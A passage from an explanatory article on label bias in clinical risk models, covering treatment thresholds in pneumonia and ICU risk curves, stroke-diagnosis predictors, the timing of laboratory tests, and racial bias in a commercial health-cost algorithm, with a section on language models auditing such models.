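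Lengerich and colleagues simulated eight cases of this kind, combining strict and loose adherence with four assumptions about the treatment: that it flattens risk, limits risk, lowers the substance in the blood, or gives everyone the same benefit. Every oddity in the resulting curves was either a jump or a change of direction.

This search finds badly placed thresholds but will miss a well-placed one. In the example, a guideline set below 30 would leave an upward jump, because patients would start treatment at levels where it does more harm than good. If the guideline were set at 30, the recorded rate would climb to 15% and stay there, with no jump or hump. A doctor deciding whether a patient at 70 needs treatment would be just as badly misled, because the curve would still show a 15% risk when the untreated risk is 35%. A smooth curve is therefore no evidence that the labels record what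 would happen without treatment.

### Searching the curves

The search starts from a GAM built out of small decision trees, using software introduced in *InterpretML* (2019). The training program cycles through the inputs, fitting a tree for each one that splits patients at certain values of that input and adjusts each group's risk to reduce the remaining error. Each adjustment is tiny, so the order of the inputs makes no difference. After many rounds, the sum of an input's trees is its risk curve. Because trees split at exact values, the curve is a staircase and can follow a sudden change that a smooth curve would blur.

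Like the 2015 team, Lengerich and colleagues train on 100 bootstrap samples (resampled versions of the data) to get a confidence interval for each curve. The software's default is 10 samples.

A staircase consists entirely of jumps, so the program has to distinguish an abrupt change from the small steps that make up a slope. At each threshold tⱼ, it replaces the curve between the two neighbouring thresholds with a straight line,

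f̃(x) = yⱼ₋₁ + (yⱼ₊₁ − yⱼ₋₁) × (x − tⱼ₋₁) / (tⱼ₊₁ − tⱼ₋₁),

where the y's are the heights of the curve, and leaves the rest alone. Then it compares how probable the recorded deaths and survivals are under the two versions:

T = log P(Y | X, f) − log P(Y | X, f̃).

A large positive T means that the step fits the patients near that threshold better than the sloping line does. If the comparison uses the training patients, it favors the step, because training fitted the step but not the line to their outcomes. The paper also simplifies T to a sum over the values of one curve, which is not exact for a yes-or-no outcome because each patient's probability depends on all the curves together.

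To find humps, the program calculates the slope around each threshold and keeps only its sign, ignoring flat stretches. A curve that climbs and then falls becomes a sequence such as + + + + − − −. Changepoint detection, a standard statistical method, then estimates where the sign switches, and the bootstrap samples show how stable that point is.

The program reports peaks in the risk curve but ignores dips. Many measurements have a healthy range in the middle, with danger on both sides, so a physician would expect a dip there. A peak in the middle is harder to explain biologically, since it means patients with more extreme values do better. In the pneumonia data, the creatinine curve has a dip around the healthy value of 1 mg/dL and a peak around 3.5.

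Ignoring dips saves doctors from reading a long list of healthy ranges, but the search would miss a treatment that mainly helped patients near the middle, because the treatment would deepen a dip. Both tests also need an input with many ordered values. The search could not have found the asthma pattern, because asthma is either present or absent and so has no curve to search for a jump or a hump.

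### Four measurements in intensive care

Lengerich and colleagues first identified jumps and humps in the pneumonia records from the 1980s. Mortality risk rose quickly as blood urea nitrogen went from 30 to 40 mg/dL, then stayed level up to 80. In women the rise was more gradual, from 30 to 50, and the researchers take this as a sign that doctors applied a threshold more strictly to men.

Risk also jumped when systolic blood pressure fell below 80 mmHg. The researchers interpreted this as another treatment threshold, but a helpful treatment started below 80 should lower the recorded risk there. In their own model, a rise would mean that treatment started too early and did harm. A simpler possible explanation is that patients with such low pressure already have failing circulation.

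The pneumonia file contains no treatment data, so they used MIMIC, a database of stays at Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center. They took the intensive care patients from three successive releases: 24,509 stays in MIMIC-II, 27,349 in MIMIC-III and 76,540 in MIMIC-IV.

| Measurement | What the curves showed | Matching treatment in MIMIC-IV |
|---|---|---|
| Blood urea nitrogen | In MIMIC-II, a steep rise from 20 to 35 mg/dL, then level to 100; much weaker in later releases | None reported |
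| Age | Jumps at 50, 55 and 60 that later smoothed out; a rise at 80 in all three releases | None reported |
| Sodium | Risk falls from 150 mEq/L in all three releases | More water and electrolyte replacement near 150 |
| Creatinine | Highest risk at 3–5 mg/dL in MIMIC-IV, a stronger hump than in MIMIC-III | Continuous renal replacement rises sharply at 3 and again at 6 |

Lengerich and colleagues attribute the change in the urea curve to better treatment and to scores that combine urea with other measurements. The hospital may also have admitted different patients over the years. The models may not all have adjusted for the same inputs, because the researchers kept any input that appeared in at least two of the three releases. If better treatment flattened the curve, patients benefited, but the curve is now a worse guide to what would happen to them without that treatment.

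The rise at 80, like the jump at 86 in the pneumonia model, would fit a hospital that treats its oldest patients less aggressively. Again, no treatment records support this explanation.

The healthy range for sodium is 135 to 145. Risk rises on both sides of it, as physicians would expect, but patients above 155 had a lower risk than patients at 145. Around 150, where the risk starts to fall, doctors gave more free water, sterile water, dextrose solution, half-strength saline and potassium phosphate. Lengerich and colleagues conclude that doctors treat severe cases aggressively and mild ones too little. As with asthma, an accurate model of these records will rate severe cases as lower risk than mild ones.

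### Other explanations for the creatinine hump

Continuous renal replacement therapy is a slow form of dialysis that runs around the clock in intensive care. Lengerich and colleagues write that such treatment, along with closer monitoring, has brought the risk of death for patients with severely raised creatinine below that of patients with healthy levels. They suggest using such treatment more widely at lower creatinine levels.

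The treatment records support this account, because treatment becomes more common as creatinine rises. But doctors start the therapy when kidneys fail, so anything else that changes as kidneys fail will also line up with the curve. The match is also rough, because use of the therapy first rises sharply at 3 mg/dL, yet patients between 3 and 5 have the highest risk of all. This could happen if doctors follow the treatment threshold loosely, since the peak in the invented example also came a little after doctors began treating, but it could also happen if the therapy had no effect.

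A high rate of treatment can even be a sign that patients are at high risk of dying. *Impact of Renal Replacement Therapy on Mortality and Renal Outcomes* covers 124,182 Korean intensive care patients with acute kidney injury, a sudden loss of kidney function. Hospital mortality was 59% for patients on continuous therapy, 24% for those on ordinary dialysis and 31% for those on neither. Mortality remained higher with continuous therapy after adjustment for other differences, most likely because doctors give it to the sickest patients.

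People with very high creatinine may also differ from those with moderately high creatinine. Patients on long-term dialysis can live with high levels for years, and they often enter intensive care for another reason, such as an infection. The review *Outcomes of Chronic Hemodialysis Patients in the Intensive Care Unit* (Chan and Ostermann, 2013) cites a large database in which 21% of 797 long-term dialysis patients died in intensive care, compared with 54% of 1,847 patients who needed renal replacement for acute kidney injury.

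Those two death rates are enough to produce a falling curve if the share of patients on long-term dialysis rises with creatinine. Suppose that share is 10% at a creatinine of 4 and 60% at a creatinine of 8, and that the other patients have acute kidney injury that needs renal replacement. The death rate would be 51% at the lower level and 34% at the higher one, even if all patients got the same hospital care. The shares are invented, but Chan and Ostermann also cite a Canadian study in which APACHE II overestimated deaths among dialysis patients by a factor of 2.5. That resembles the mismatch in MIMIC-IV, where APACHE II's estimated risk keeps rising with creatinine while the recorded risk falls.

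This explanation accounts less well for the claim that risk drops below the healthy level. In a British database, 26% of long-term dialysis patients died in intensive care, compared with 21% of other patients. *Sepsis in end-stage renal disease patients* found a wider gap in hospital deaths among people with sepsis, 49% against 32%, and part of the gap remained after adjustment. However, two Canadian studies in Chan and Ostermann's review found similar one-year mortality for dialysis patients and people with healthy kidneys after adjusting for differences such as age and severity of illness. A GAM's curve also adjusts for the other inputs, so it could be near the healthy level for the same reason.

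If long-term dialysis patients explain the hump, the recorded risk would still reflect treatment, but their dialysis would have begun long before they reached intensive care. The hump would then give no reason to expect that more continuous therapy would save people with a creatinine of 4. Retraining the GAM without these patients would show how much of the hump they account for.

Chang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Association between predialysis creatinine and mortality in acute kidney injury patients*, studied 1,600 American intensive care patients who were all on dialysis for acute kidney injury, excluding anyone with advanced chronic kidney disease. Of the patients whose creatinine before dialysis was 4 mg/dL or more, 22% died within 30 days, compared with 45% of those below 4. After the team adjusted for other illnesses, organ support and laboratory results, patients below 4 still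 had 1.77 times the odds of dying. The pattern was the same in 694 patients from MIMIC-III, one of the releases that Lengerich and colleagues used. *Continuous renal replacement therapy outcomes in acute kidney injury* also found lower mortality above 3 mg/dL among patients who all received continuous dialysis.

Everyone in these comparisons had renal replacement, so differences in who received it can't explain the gap. Chang and colleagues point instead to what affects creatinine levels. Muscles produce creatinine, so wasted or malnourished patients have less, and excess fluid dilutes it. Fluid overload affected 30% of their low-creatinine group and 14% of the high group, and the low group also had more failure in organs other than the kidneys. But the choice of patients probably exaggerates the pattern. Someone with fairly low creatinine usually needs another serious problem before a doctor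 starts dialysis, so a study restricted to dialysis patients will include unusually sick people at the low end.

Few patients have extreme values, so a handful of survivors can bend the end of a curve. *Trajectory models of serum creatinine and 28-day mortality in critically ill patients* (2026) examines people with both sepsis and type 2 diabetes. Their risk of death rose as creatinine went from 1.5 to 3.0 mg/dL and then levelled off, while the confidence interval widened, possibly because there were fewer patients and they varied more. Lengerich and colleagues rely on bootstrap intervals to detect this problem. The intervals help when there are few patients, but they would stay narrow if a large group of long-term dialysis patients caused a fall in risk.

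### Stronger tests of a treatment threshold

A regression discontinuity design would use the same kind of records more rigorously. It compares patients just below a threshold c with patients just above it, on the assumption that they hardly differ except in how likely they are to get treatment. The estimated effect of treatment is

(jump in death rate at c) / (jump in share treated at c).

If the share of patients treated rose from 20% to 60% at the threshold while the death rate fell from 30% to 26%, the estimate would be −4/40. This would mean that treatment lowered the risk of death by 10 percentage points among patients who got it because they were above the threshold. The jump test gives only the numerator, which is the change in the death rate.

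The design can also be checked, because age, blood pressure and other characteristics should not jump at the threshold, and no other treatment should begin there. It needs the test result that doctors had when they made the decision, and it applies only to patients near the threshold. It also needs treatment to change sharply there, so it suits the jumps that appear when doctors follow a threshold strictly, not the humps that appear when they follow it loosely. The sharp rises in renal replacement at 3 and 6 mg/dL would be natural places to try it.

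A prospective study can go further by changing the treatment itself, as the STARRT-AKI trial did for renal replacement therapy. The trial randomly assigned patients with severe acute kidney injury to start the therapy within 12 hours or to wait until a conventional reason arose or the injury persisted. *A Bayesian reanalysis of the Standard versus Accelerated Initiation of Renal-Replacement Therapy* (Zampieri, da Costa and colleagues, 2022) covers its 2,927 patients. In the early group 97% received the therapy, compared with 62% in the waiting group, yet 44% of each group died within 90 days. The estimated difference in mortality was 0.13 percentage points, with a 95% interval from −3.3 to +3.4. Among survivors, 10% of the early group and 6% of the waiting group still needed dialysis at 90 days.

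This is strong evidence that wider use of renal replacement would not save many lives, though it doesn't cover every patient under the hump in the mortality curve. According to *Fluid balance and renal replacement therapy initiation strategy*, the trial excluded people with advanced chronic kidney disease, people who urgently needed the therapy, and people whose doctors felt sure that they should start at once or wait. Earlier trials had disagreed. *Renal Replacement Techniques in Septic Shock* describes a single-centre trial of 231 patients, which found that starting early saved lives, and a multicentre trial of 620 patients, which found no difference. Lengerich and colleagues say that prospective studies are needed to establish that thresholds cause the patterns they found.

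### Language models as readers of risk curves

The jump and hump tests find only jumps and humps. *LLMs Understand Glass-Box Models, Discover Surprises, and Suggest Repairs* (Lengerich, Bordt and colleagues, 2023) describes a broader search, in which some of the same researchers gave the curves to a language model. A staircase curve can be written exactly as a list of intervals with the height and confidence limits for each. The whole pneumonia model was too long for GPT-4 to process at once, so the researchers' program, TalkToEBM, gave GPT-4 one curve at a time, prompted it to summarize anything abnormal, and then prompted it to rank the surprises.

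GPT-4's output flagged the fall in risk at high creatinine and listed two possible explanations, too few patients or more aggressive care, but did not mention long-term dialysis or muscle mass. It also described the risk for sodium between 0 and 110 as surprisingly low and gave aggressive treatment of severe sodium deficiency as a possible reason. But staff entered 0 in this database for normal or missing values. Nobody has a sodium level of 0, so the low risk in that interval very probably comes from patients whose sodium was normal or unmeasured. The text given to GPT-4 did not include the number of patients in each interval, so the model could not have detected the large number of zeros.

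People can also misread the curves. Lengerich and colleagues asked GPT-4 for the average risk of an 82-year-old. It converted the age curve's value of 0.29 directly into a probability of 57.2%, and they called the answer correct. But 0.29 is only what age adds to the log-odds. About 11% of the patients in the file died, so the risk for an otherwise average 82-year-old would be nearer 14%.

The weaker GPT-3.5 listed five surprising findings about pneumonia patients even though the researchers had given it no model. GPT-4 declined to interpret curves it had not seen. Both systems' training data may have included papers about the pneumonia model, so a correct answer could come from memory. Bordt, Lengerich and colleagues checked for this by altering curves (*Data Science with LLMs and Interpretable Models*, 2024). When they swapped men and women in a model of survival on the *Titanic*, GPT-4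 described the altered curve and called it counterintuitive. GPT-4 also read 64 of 75 values correctly and found the largest jump in 27 of 31 curves. A clinician rated its comments on creatinine as accurate and potentially useful, but nobody tested its explanations against treatment records.

In *Auditing black-box clinical prediction models with a large language model through queries*, Liu and Yang (2026) ran a much harder test with a current model, GPT-6 Astra. They trained eight models on data from a large stroke trial and made 24 altered copies, each with one planted flaw: an underestimated group of patients, a reversed risk factor or an implausible step. GPT-6 Astra could only submit invented patients and receive predictions, without seeing any curves. It audited each model three times, found the planted flaw in 69 of 72 attempts and almost always listed it first.

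A script written to detect the flaws found all 24, but the people who wrote it knew what to look for and gave it a list of established risk factors. The prompt also helped GPT-6 Astra by naming the three kinds of problem. The planted steps were large, too. Each was 1.0 on the log-odds scale, which is more than the entire rise of the age curve in the 2015 pneumonia model.

Smaller features caused more difficulty. Of the 1,089 reported problems that Liu and Yang could check, 60% failed a test they had fixed in advance. Most of these described something that was in the model but fell below the test's cut-off of 0.25, nearly always a small step in a tree-based model. Another 15% of the checkable reports described something they could not find in the model. An analyst looking for treatment thresholds would have to sort through many small steps, because tree-based models produce them even where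 no doctor follows a threshold.

Liu and Yang also checked whether unexpected relationships held up in patients who joined the trial later, which the TalkToEBM researchers had not done. Of the 601 relationships that GPT-6 Astra reported from the eight unaltered models, 11% held up, compared with 6% of randomly chosen pairs of inputs and 28% of a shorter list from an ordinary regression scan. After they discarded relationships that failed the same check in the training data, the rates were 33% for GPT-6 Astra and 30% for the scan. This kind of check removes noise, but a pattern caused by doctors' habits would pass it as long as the habits lasted.

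## Stroke codes and health costs as measures of illness

The pneumonia and intensive care models predicted death, which hospitals rarely miss. Many other health models predict something that exists only because a patient received care, such as a diagnosis code or a bill. If someone has a mild stroke and stays at home, no stroke code appears in their records.

Label bias was easy to suspect in a model of stroke diagnoses because several of its leading predictors had no obvious connection with strokes. The predictors in a commercial model of health costs would probably have looked sensible. Researchers found the bias in that model by comparing its scores with other evidence about patients' health.

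### What predicts a stroke diagnosis

Early signs of a stroke, such as dizziness, are easy to mistake for something minor, so an emergency doctor would welcome a warning about which patients are at risk. Mullainathan and Obermeyer (2017), in *Does Machine Learning Automate Moral Hazard and Error?*, used records from a hospital emergency department to build such a forecast. They fitted a logistic regression that predicted a stroke diagnosis soon after the visit from patients' demographics and earlier diagnoses. The leading predictors included:

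- an earlier stroke
- a past accidental injury
- an abnormal breast finding
- a history of cardiovascular disease
- colon cancer screening
- acute sinusitis

An earlier stroke and cardiovascular disease are established risk factors. The other four look out of place, but all four appear in the records only if the patient went to a doctor. For example, a person who sprains a wrist and waits for it to heal has no injury code.

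Mullainathan and Obermeyer suggest that the label works the same way. For a stroke code to appear, a person has to have symptoms, decide to seek care, and see a doctor who orders the right test and makes the diagnosis. People who readily go to the doctor for a screening or a blocked nose are also more likely to go when one arm feels weak. If the test finds every stroke and gives no false alarms, the chance of a code is

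P(code | X) = P(stroke | X) × P(seeks care | stroke, X) × P(tested | stroke, seeks care, X).

Suppose, with invented numbers, that 2% of patients have a stroke whether or not they have been screened for colon cancer. Among those who have a stroke, 90% of screened patients seek care and doctors test 90% of those who do, compared with 60% and 70% for unscreened patients. The records will then show strokes in 1.62% of screened patients and 0.84% of unscreened patients. A model trained on these records would learn that screening nearly doubles the odds of a stroke, adding about 0.66 to the log-odds, even though screening has no effect on stroke risk in this example.

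If the designers meant the code to record strokes, this is label bias, because some patients' labels are wrong. Mullainathan and Obermeyer stress that health data have errors in the inputs as well as the outcomes, and that a model can reproduce and magnify existing errors. "Moral hazard" in their title is economists' term for using more care because an insurer pays for it. A hospital that tested patients according to this model would give more tests to people who already use a lot of care. It would then find more of their strokes, and the next model trained on its records would rate these patients as even riskier.

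The odd predictors have other possible explanations. A fall can result from an earlier stroke that nobody noticed, and a neck injury can tear an artery and cause a stroke. Some patients stop blood thinners before a colonoscopy, which may briefly raise their risk of stroke. But each of these explains only one predictor, while a readiness to seek care would explain all four. An analyst could test that explanation by looking only at severe strokes, since almost everyone who has one goes to hospital. If colon cancer screening still predicted severe strokes, readiness to seek care would be a poor explanation for that link.

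*Disparate Treatment and Outcomes in Emergency Departments* (Philip and Ozkaya, 2024) gives more direct evidence about the testing step. It used doctors' later records to identify strokes that emergency departments had missed. In Florida, emergency departments were roughly twice as likely to miss a stroke in a Black patient as in other patients, mostly because physicians tested Black patients less often. *Diagnosing Physician Error* (Mullainathan and Obermeyer, 2022) found that physicians tested some patients too much for heart attack and others too little, and gave too much weight to typical symptoms such as chest pain. A label that depends on a heart attack test will therefore miss more heart attacks in patients with unusual symptoms.

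Some of these errors would not produce an odd predictor. If a stroke model had no input for race, its underestimate for Black patients would be spread across many ordinary inputs, and someone inspecting the model would have little reason to suspect it.

### The timing of laboratory tests

A doctor's decision to order a test depends on how ill the patient seems, so the order itself contains information about the patient's health. In *Biases in electronic health record data*, Agniel, Kohane and Weber (2018) measured how well orders for 272 types of laboratory test predicted whether a patient would be alive three years later. They used the records of all 669,452 eligible patients seen at two Boston hospitals in one year.

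The first analysis was based only on whether a patient had had each test, not on the result. After adjustment for age, sex and race, having the test was associated with survival for 233 of the 272 types (86%). Tested patients were more likely to die for 211 of these types and less likely to die for the other 22, which included cholesterol tests and others that doctors typically order at routine check-ups.

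Then they fitted generalized additive models to compare how well a test's timing and its result predicted survival. Timing meant the hour, the day of the week and the interval since the patient's previous test of the same type. They could make this comparison for 210 types of test. For 174 of these, the timing, the result or both improved on a prediction from age, sex and race alone. Timing predicted survival better than the result did for 118 of the 174 (68%).

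For example, doctors use white blood cell counts to look for infection and other illness, and both high and low values are warning signs.

| When the doctor ordered the test | Result | Alive three years later |
|---|---|---|
| 4 am | Normal | 85.4% |
| 4 pm | Low | 93.0% |
| 4 pm | High | 91.4% |
| Less than a day after the previous test | Normal | 78.9% |
| At least a year after the previous test | Low | 97.4% |
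| At least a year after the previous test | High | 95.3% |

A patient with a normal blood count at 4 am was more likely to die than a patient with an abnormal count at 4 pm, because doctors seldom order blood tests at night unless they are worried. Whether the patient was staying in the hospital explained only part of this pattern.

Agniel and colleagues deliberately kept their models simple, using one type of test at a time and no information about diagnoses or drugs. Much of the advantage of timing comes from the interval between tests. When they used only one test per patient, so that there was no interval, the hour of the test was the best single predictor for 104 types of test and the numerical result was the best for 106.

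These findings support the account of the stroke label only indirectly. The stroke label depends partly on testing, whereas the label in the Boston data was death, which happens whether or not anybody orders a test, so the timing of tests there did mark sicker patients. In both cases testing is far from random, so a diagnosis that requires a test will reflect whatever leads doctors to order it.

A risk curve for the hour of a blood test would dip or jump in the early morning. Readers could easily mistake this for a biological rhythm, because some substances in the blood do vary over the day. The review *Using routinely collected clinical data for circadian medicine* describes a similar case, in which researchers attributed a 24-hour pattern in the glucose levels of critically ill patients to the body clock. Later work showed that at least part of the pattern arose because staff took more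 samples from sicker patients.

Analysts can also measure how much testing patterns influence their own models. *Routine laboratory trajectories predict organ-level complications in cancer* identifies tests that clinicians order because they suspect a problem as a source of bias, and includes control analyses of how much the pattern of testing contributes to its predictions.

### A score that predicted costs accurately

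American health systems run care management programmes, which give people with complicated illnesses extra appointments and more attention from nurses. Because places are expensive, they use commercial algorithms to choose patients. By industry estimates, these algorithms assess roughly 200 million people a year. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) studied one of the most widely used.

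They obtained its scores for 43,539 White and 6,079 Black primary care patients at a large academic hospital between 2013 and 2015. The algorithm used the previous year's insurance claims, including age, sex, type of insurance, diagnoses, procedures, medications and detailed costs. It did not use race. The label was the patient's total medical cost in the following year. The hospital automatically identified anyone with a score above the 97th percentile as a candidate for the programme, and asked doctors to consider patients above the 55th.

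The score predicted costs about equally well for Black and White patients. At the median score, Black patients later had costs of $5,147 and White patients $4,995. In the top 5% of scores, the costs were $35,541 and $34,059. An auditor who compared the predictions with the cost labels in each group would have found little wrong.

But Black patients were considerably sicker than White patients with the same score. At the 97th percentile, they averaged 4.8 active chronic conditions, 26% more than the 3.8 among White patients. They also had higher blood pressure, more severe diabetes and worse kidney function.

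Both findings can be true because health systems spent less on Black patients than on equally ill White patients. The difference was $1,801 a year among patients with the same number of chronic illnesses and $1,144 among patients with the same specific illnesses. Suppose a health system spends $2,500 a year per condition on White patients and $2,000 on Black patients. If a model that predicts costs perfectly gives a White patient and a Black patient the same score of $10,000, the White patient has four conditions and the Black patient has five. Making the cost predictions more accurate would not remove this difference in illness.

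Obermeyer and colleagues measured the difference in spending directly but relied on other research to explain it. Because all the patients had insurance, the researchers pointed to other obstacles, such as transport, work and child care, and to the relationship between patients and doctors. In one trial they cited, Black patients accepted more of the recommended preventive care when randomly assigned to a Black doctor. Obermeyer and colleagues' own data also showed that Black patients had lower costs for surgery and specialists but higher costs for emergency visits and dialysis, which would be consistent with getting less care early on.

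The researchers simulated a correction to show how the bias affected enrolment. They replaced healthier White patients just above the cut-off with sicker Black patients just below it, until the patients at the margin were equally healthy. With the cut-off at the 97th percentile, this raised the share of Black patients among those automatically selected from 17.7% to 46.5%.

### Why the predictors would have looked sensible

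Obermeyer and colleagues did not publish the algorithm's weights, so we can only judge what a reader would have noticed. Its inputs were ones a doctor would expect to matter, since people with heart failure, many medications and large bills last year will probably need more care next year. A curve that rose with past spending would have seemed right, unlike a curve that fell with asthma.

The algorithm had no race term to inspect, and adding one might not have helped. Since Black and White patients with the same score had nearly the same later costs, race could add little to the prediction once the model included past spending and the other claims. The race term might have been close to zero, which a reader could easily have taken as a sign that the algorithm was unbiased. A race term would be more informative in a readable model that predicted costs from only current illnesses and race.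 Given the difference in spending, it would probably show lower predicted costs for Black patients than for equally ill White patients, which might prompt someone to look for the reason.

The label's name was the best clue to its bias. Anyone who applied the Oracle Test by imagining a tool that predicted costs perfectly could have asked whether equally ill people have equal costs. Researchers had known for at least two decades that they often do not. Finding the bias this way would have required knowledge of American health care but no access to the model's weights.

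Automated inspection would face the same difficulty. When GPT-6 Astra audited the stroke models in Liu and Yang's 2026 experiment, it looked for planted relationships that conflicted with medical knowledge. A cost model in which both more illness and more past care raise the score has no such conflict.

Doctors did not correct much of the bias. The system showed them information from each patient's records and prompted them to consider enrolment, and 19.2% of the patients who eventually enrolled were Black. Picking patients at random from the same score bands would have made this figure 18.3%, while picking those predicted to have the most chronic conditions would have made it 26.9%. Enrolment also depended on administrative rules, so these figures do not reflect the doctors' judgement alone.

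### Comparing the score with a second measure

Obermeyer and colleagues' comparison can be used as a general test of labels. It checks whether people with the same score also have the same value of something closer to the target variable. With R as the score, L as the label and H as another measure of health, an analyst would proceed as follows:

1. Collect the scores that people received at the time of the decision, along with their later values of L and H.
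2. Divide people into narrow bands by score.
3. Within each band, compare the average of L between groups.
4. Within each band, compare the average of H between the same groups.
5. Repeat the comparison with other measures of health, preferably ones recorded in a different way.

In the cost case, the results were

E[L | R, Black] ≈ E[L | R, White], but E[H | R, Black] > E[H | R, White].

This combination suggests that the relation between the label and health differs by group. The analyst can use the test even on a model whose workings nobody understands.

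The test needs more data than inspection does. Someone has to record group membership, even if the model doesn't use it, and link the scores to later health records. Outside researchers rarely have these data for a commercial product. The decision must also not have changed H much before H is measured. If the programme had greatly improved the health of the patients it enrolled, their later health would have been a poor guide to their needs, so Obermeyer and colleagues ran several checks to rule out a large effect.

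The most demanding requirement concerns the errors in H. Mhasawade, D'Amour and Pfohl (2024), in *A Causal Perspective On Label Bias*, set out what the second measure must satisfy. In the simplest case, H is a consequence of the true state of health, Y. It must then be unrelated to group membership among people with the same Y:

H ⊥ A | Y,

where A is the group and ⊥ means "is independent of". If this holds, a difference in H between groups at the same score implies that Y differs too. The reverse does not follow. H might be too crude to register a real difference, so equal values of H do not show that the score is fair unless H is also informative enough.

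The logic changes if the second measure is a cause of the target, as blood pressure today is a cause of having a stroke next year. If blood pressure accounts for every difference between the groups in stroke risk, equal blood pressure at equal scores does imply equal stroke risk. A difference in blood pressure now implies a difference in stroke risk only under further assumptions.

The count of chronic conditions may not fully meet the requirement, because it depends on diagnoses, and people who see doctors less often have fewer chances to be diagnosed. Black patients in the study averaged 4.31 outpatient visits a year and White patients 4.94. But a flawed second measure can still be useful when an analyst knows which way it errs. If doctors missed more illness in Black patients, the true gap in health was probably larger than the recorded one.

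Laboratory results and blood pressure readings depend less on a doctor's diagnosis than stroke codes do. Black patients' systolic blood pressure was 5.7 mmHg higher than that of White patients with the same risk score, and their HbA1c, a measure of blood sugar over several months, was 0.6 percentage points higher. These measures exist only for patients who were tested, so the selection that Agniel and colleagues documented could affect them too. But selection would probably not make one group look sicker on all of blood pressure, diabetes, kidney function, cholesterol and anaemia.

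The comparison must also be between people with equal scores. Coots, Linn and colleagues explain in *Racial Bias in Clinical and Population Health Algorithms* why unequal selection rates are weak evidence of bias. In one set of lung cancer data, a screening threshold of 2% risk selects 74% of Black, 62% of White, 36% of Hispanic and 35% of Asian people. The rates differ mainly because estimated risk is distributed differently in each group. Forcing them to match would mean screening some people who are unlikely to benefit and missing others who are likely to. In the care programme, selection rates would have hidden the bias. Black patients made up 19.2% of those enrolled but only 11.9% of the whole sample, so they enrolled at a higher rate than White patients. The bias appeared only when the researchers compared the health of people with equal scores.

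Finally, the analyst has to choose which groups to compare. Obermeyer and colleagues found a racial difference because they compared Black and White patients. Someone reading risk curves can notice a strange pattern for asthma without having suspected it, but someone running this test would have to think of comparing patients with and without asthma.

### When an extra input makes predictions worse

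Developers often give a model every input they have, assuming that useful information will help and useless information will do no harm. Zanger-Tishler, Nyarko and Goel (2023) show in *Risk Scores, Label Bias, and Everything but the Kitchen Sink* that this assumption can fail when the label differs systematically from the target. They call any such difference label bias, so their term also covers what Tal calls proxy bias.

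Let Y be the true target, L the label, X the inputs already in the model and Z an input that the developer might add. The fuller model predicts E[L | X, Z], written here as M, and the simpler one predicts E[L | X]. From the algebra in their proof, the change in mean squared error against the true target when the developer adds Z is

E[Var(M | X)] − 2 × E[Cov(M, Y | X)].

The variance measures how much Z moves the predictions for people who are otherwise alike. The covariance measures whether those movements follow the true target. If the label is the target, or differs from it only by noise unrelated to the inputs, the covariance equals the variance and adding Z can only reduce the error. But if Z moves predictions in a direction unrelated to the target, the covariance is zero and the error grows by the whole variance. If the movements tend to go opposite to the target, the error grows by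 more than the variance.

Zanger-Tishler and colleagues illustrate the last possibility with arrests, a common stand-in for criminal behaviour. If two people have the same number of past arrests but only one lives in a heavily policed neighbourhood, that person probably committed fewer offences. They may therefore be less likely to offend again, but they are more likely to be arrested again. Adding neighbourhood to the model improves its predictions of arrest but worsens its predictions of offending.

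Whether this happens in practice depends on facts that the records lack. The researchers used data on 25,918 people arrested for felonies, but had to simulate who would offend again. Leaving out location helped when they assumed that people arrested in heavily policed areas were less likely to offend than others with the same age and record. It hurt when they assumed that those people were sufficiently more likely to offend.

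Zanger-Tishler and colleagues had better evidence for health costs, because they could use a synthetic dataset, released by Obermeyer and colleagues, that imitates the statistical patterns of the original. They trained two models to predict future costs, one using all 150 available inputs, including race, other demographics and past costs, and the other using only the 128 that described current health. They then counted how many of the patients selected by each model had at least three chronic diseases in the following year.

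The smaller model found more of these patients at every programme size tested and also selected more Black patients. The larger model did worse even though it included race. Because the smaller model left out both demographics and past costs, the comparison doesn't show how much each contributed, though past costs reflect the same differences in access to care as the label.

This result complicates the advice from the pneumonia work, where Caruana recommended keeping a suspicious input during training and editing its curve afterwards. That approach works only if somebody recognizes which curve is suspicious. Past spending would be easy to overlook because it is probably among the best predictors of the label. Testing on held-out costs would also tend to favour the larger model.

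### What a better label leaves uncorrected

Obermeyer and colleagues also tried changing the label. They trained three new models on the hospital's data in the same way, without race as an input, and looked at the patients each model placed in the top 3%.

| Label | Share of all costs in the top group | Share of all active chronic conditions | Black patients in the top group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total cost | 16.5% | 10.5% | 14.1% |
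| Avoidable cost (emergency visits and hospital stays) | 14.2% | 13.0% | 21.0% |
| Number of active chronic conditions | 12.1% | 14.8% | 26.7% |

Each model did best on its own label but could also predict the others to some extent. An evaluation based on overall accuracy could therefore have made the choice of label seem unimportant, even though that choice nearly doubled the share of Black patients in the top group.

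The improvement to 26.7% is well below the 46.5% in the earlier simulation. The two figures start from different models, and the simulation used each patient's race and actual number of conditions to make the swaps, whereas a working model has to predict that number from the previous year's claims. The 46.5% is better understood as a measure of how unequal the original selection was than as a forecast of what relabelling would achieve.

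The manufacturer repeated the analysis on 3.7 million insured patients and found that Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than White patients with the same scores. The researchers and the manufacturer then tried a label that combined health with cost, which cut this excess by 84%, to 7,758. Obermeyer and colleagues conclude that such biases can be fixed.

Tal agrees that a better label can fix proxy bias. But while the new label measures the right kind of property, illness, it measures it under the care that patients actually had, and those are the wrong conditions for predicting how much help they need. If a nurse's weekly calls keep a patient's diabetes under control, the records show few flare-ups. A model trained on those records will predict a low need for help, even if the patient would deteriorate without the calls.

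No label matches its target exactly, but Tal advises against calling every label a proxy, because that would obscure the difference between mismatches that a new label can remove and those it cannot.

A second measure of health may not expose the remaining bias either, because laboratory results, chronic conditions and hospital stays all come from the same patients under the same care. If the nurse's calls keep a patient's blood sugar low, the blood test and the label will both indicate that the patient is doing well.

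The care programme's real target is also more specific than illness. Obermeyer and colleagues acknowledge that finding the patients who would benefit most is a causal problem, and that health systems simplify it by assuming that the sickest will benefit most. In the notation used earlier, with H(1) as the number of flare-ups a patient would have in the programme and H(0) as the number without it, the relabelled model estimates E[H | X], but the health system wants to know

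E[H(0) − H(1) | X].

Suppose the programme would reduce one patient's flare-ups from five to four and a half, and another's from three to one. The relabelled model would probably rank the first patient higher, although the programme would prevent four times as many flare-ups in the second.

Predicting benefit directly can introduce a different problem. Coots and colleagues discuss a lung cancer model that estimates how many years of life a person would gain from screening. Black Americans have a lower average life expectancy, which researchers attribute to conditions such as income and where people live, so the model may predict a smaller benefit for them for reasons unrelated to how well screening works. A health system would have to decide whether to predict the benefit under those conditions or under more equal ones. Patients' records contain direct evidence only of the first.

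## Constructed hospitals whose records look alike

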